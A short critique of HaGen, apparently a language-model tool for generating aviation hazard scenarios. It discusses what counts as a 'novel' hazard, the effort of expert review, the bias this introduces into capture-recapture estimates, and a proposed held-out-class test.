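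HaGen finds new instances of known classes of failure. Mascia and colleagues define "novel" as a plausible combination of factors that nobody has listed before, not a previously unknown failure mode. The design enforces this, since the model must choose from fixed lists of values and a cause without precedent earns no credit in the score. The design also leaves out the fields that describe a second aircraft, so many hazards between aircraft are hard to represent.

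New instances are still useful. Filling a pattern's roles with the parts of a particular system is slow, and a language model could suggest many ways to do it. But if a model produces 21,000 scenarios in an afternoon, experts have to review them all, so a good filter matters more than speed. Two teams that use the same model will also tend to find the same hazards, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of hazards would be too low.

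Researchers could test whether such a tool can discover a new class by removing every report of one class, such as mode confusion, from its data and examples, and letting it describe causes in free text. If the tool still produced scenarios involving mode confusion, that would be some evidence of discovery, but the evidence would be weak if the language model's training data already covered mode confusion, which is very likely for any class that engineers have named.
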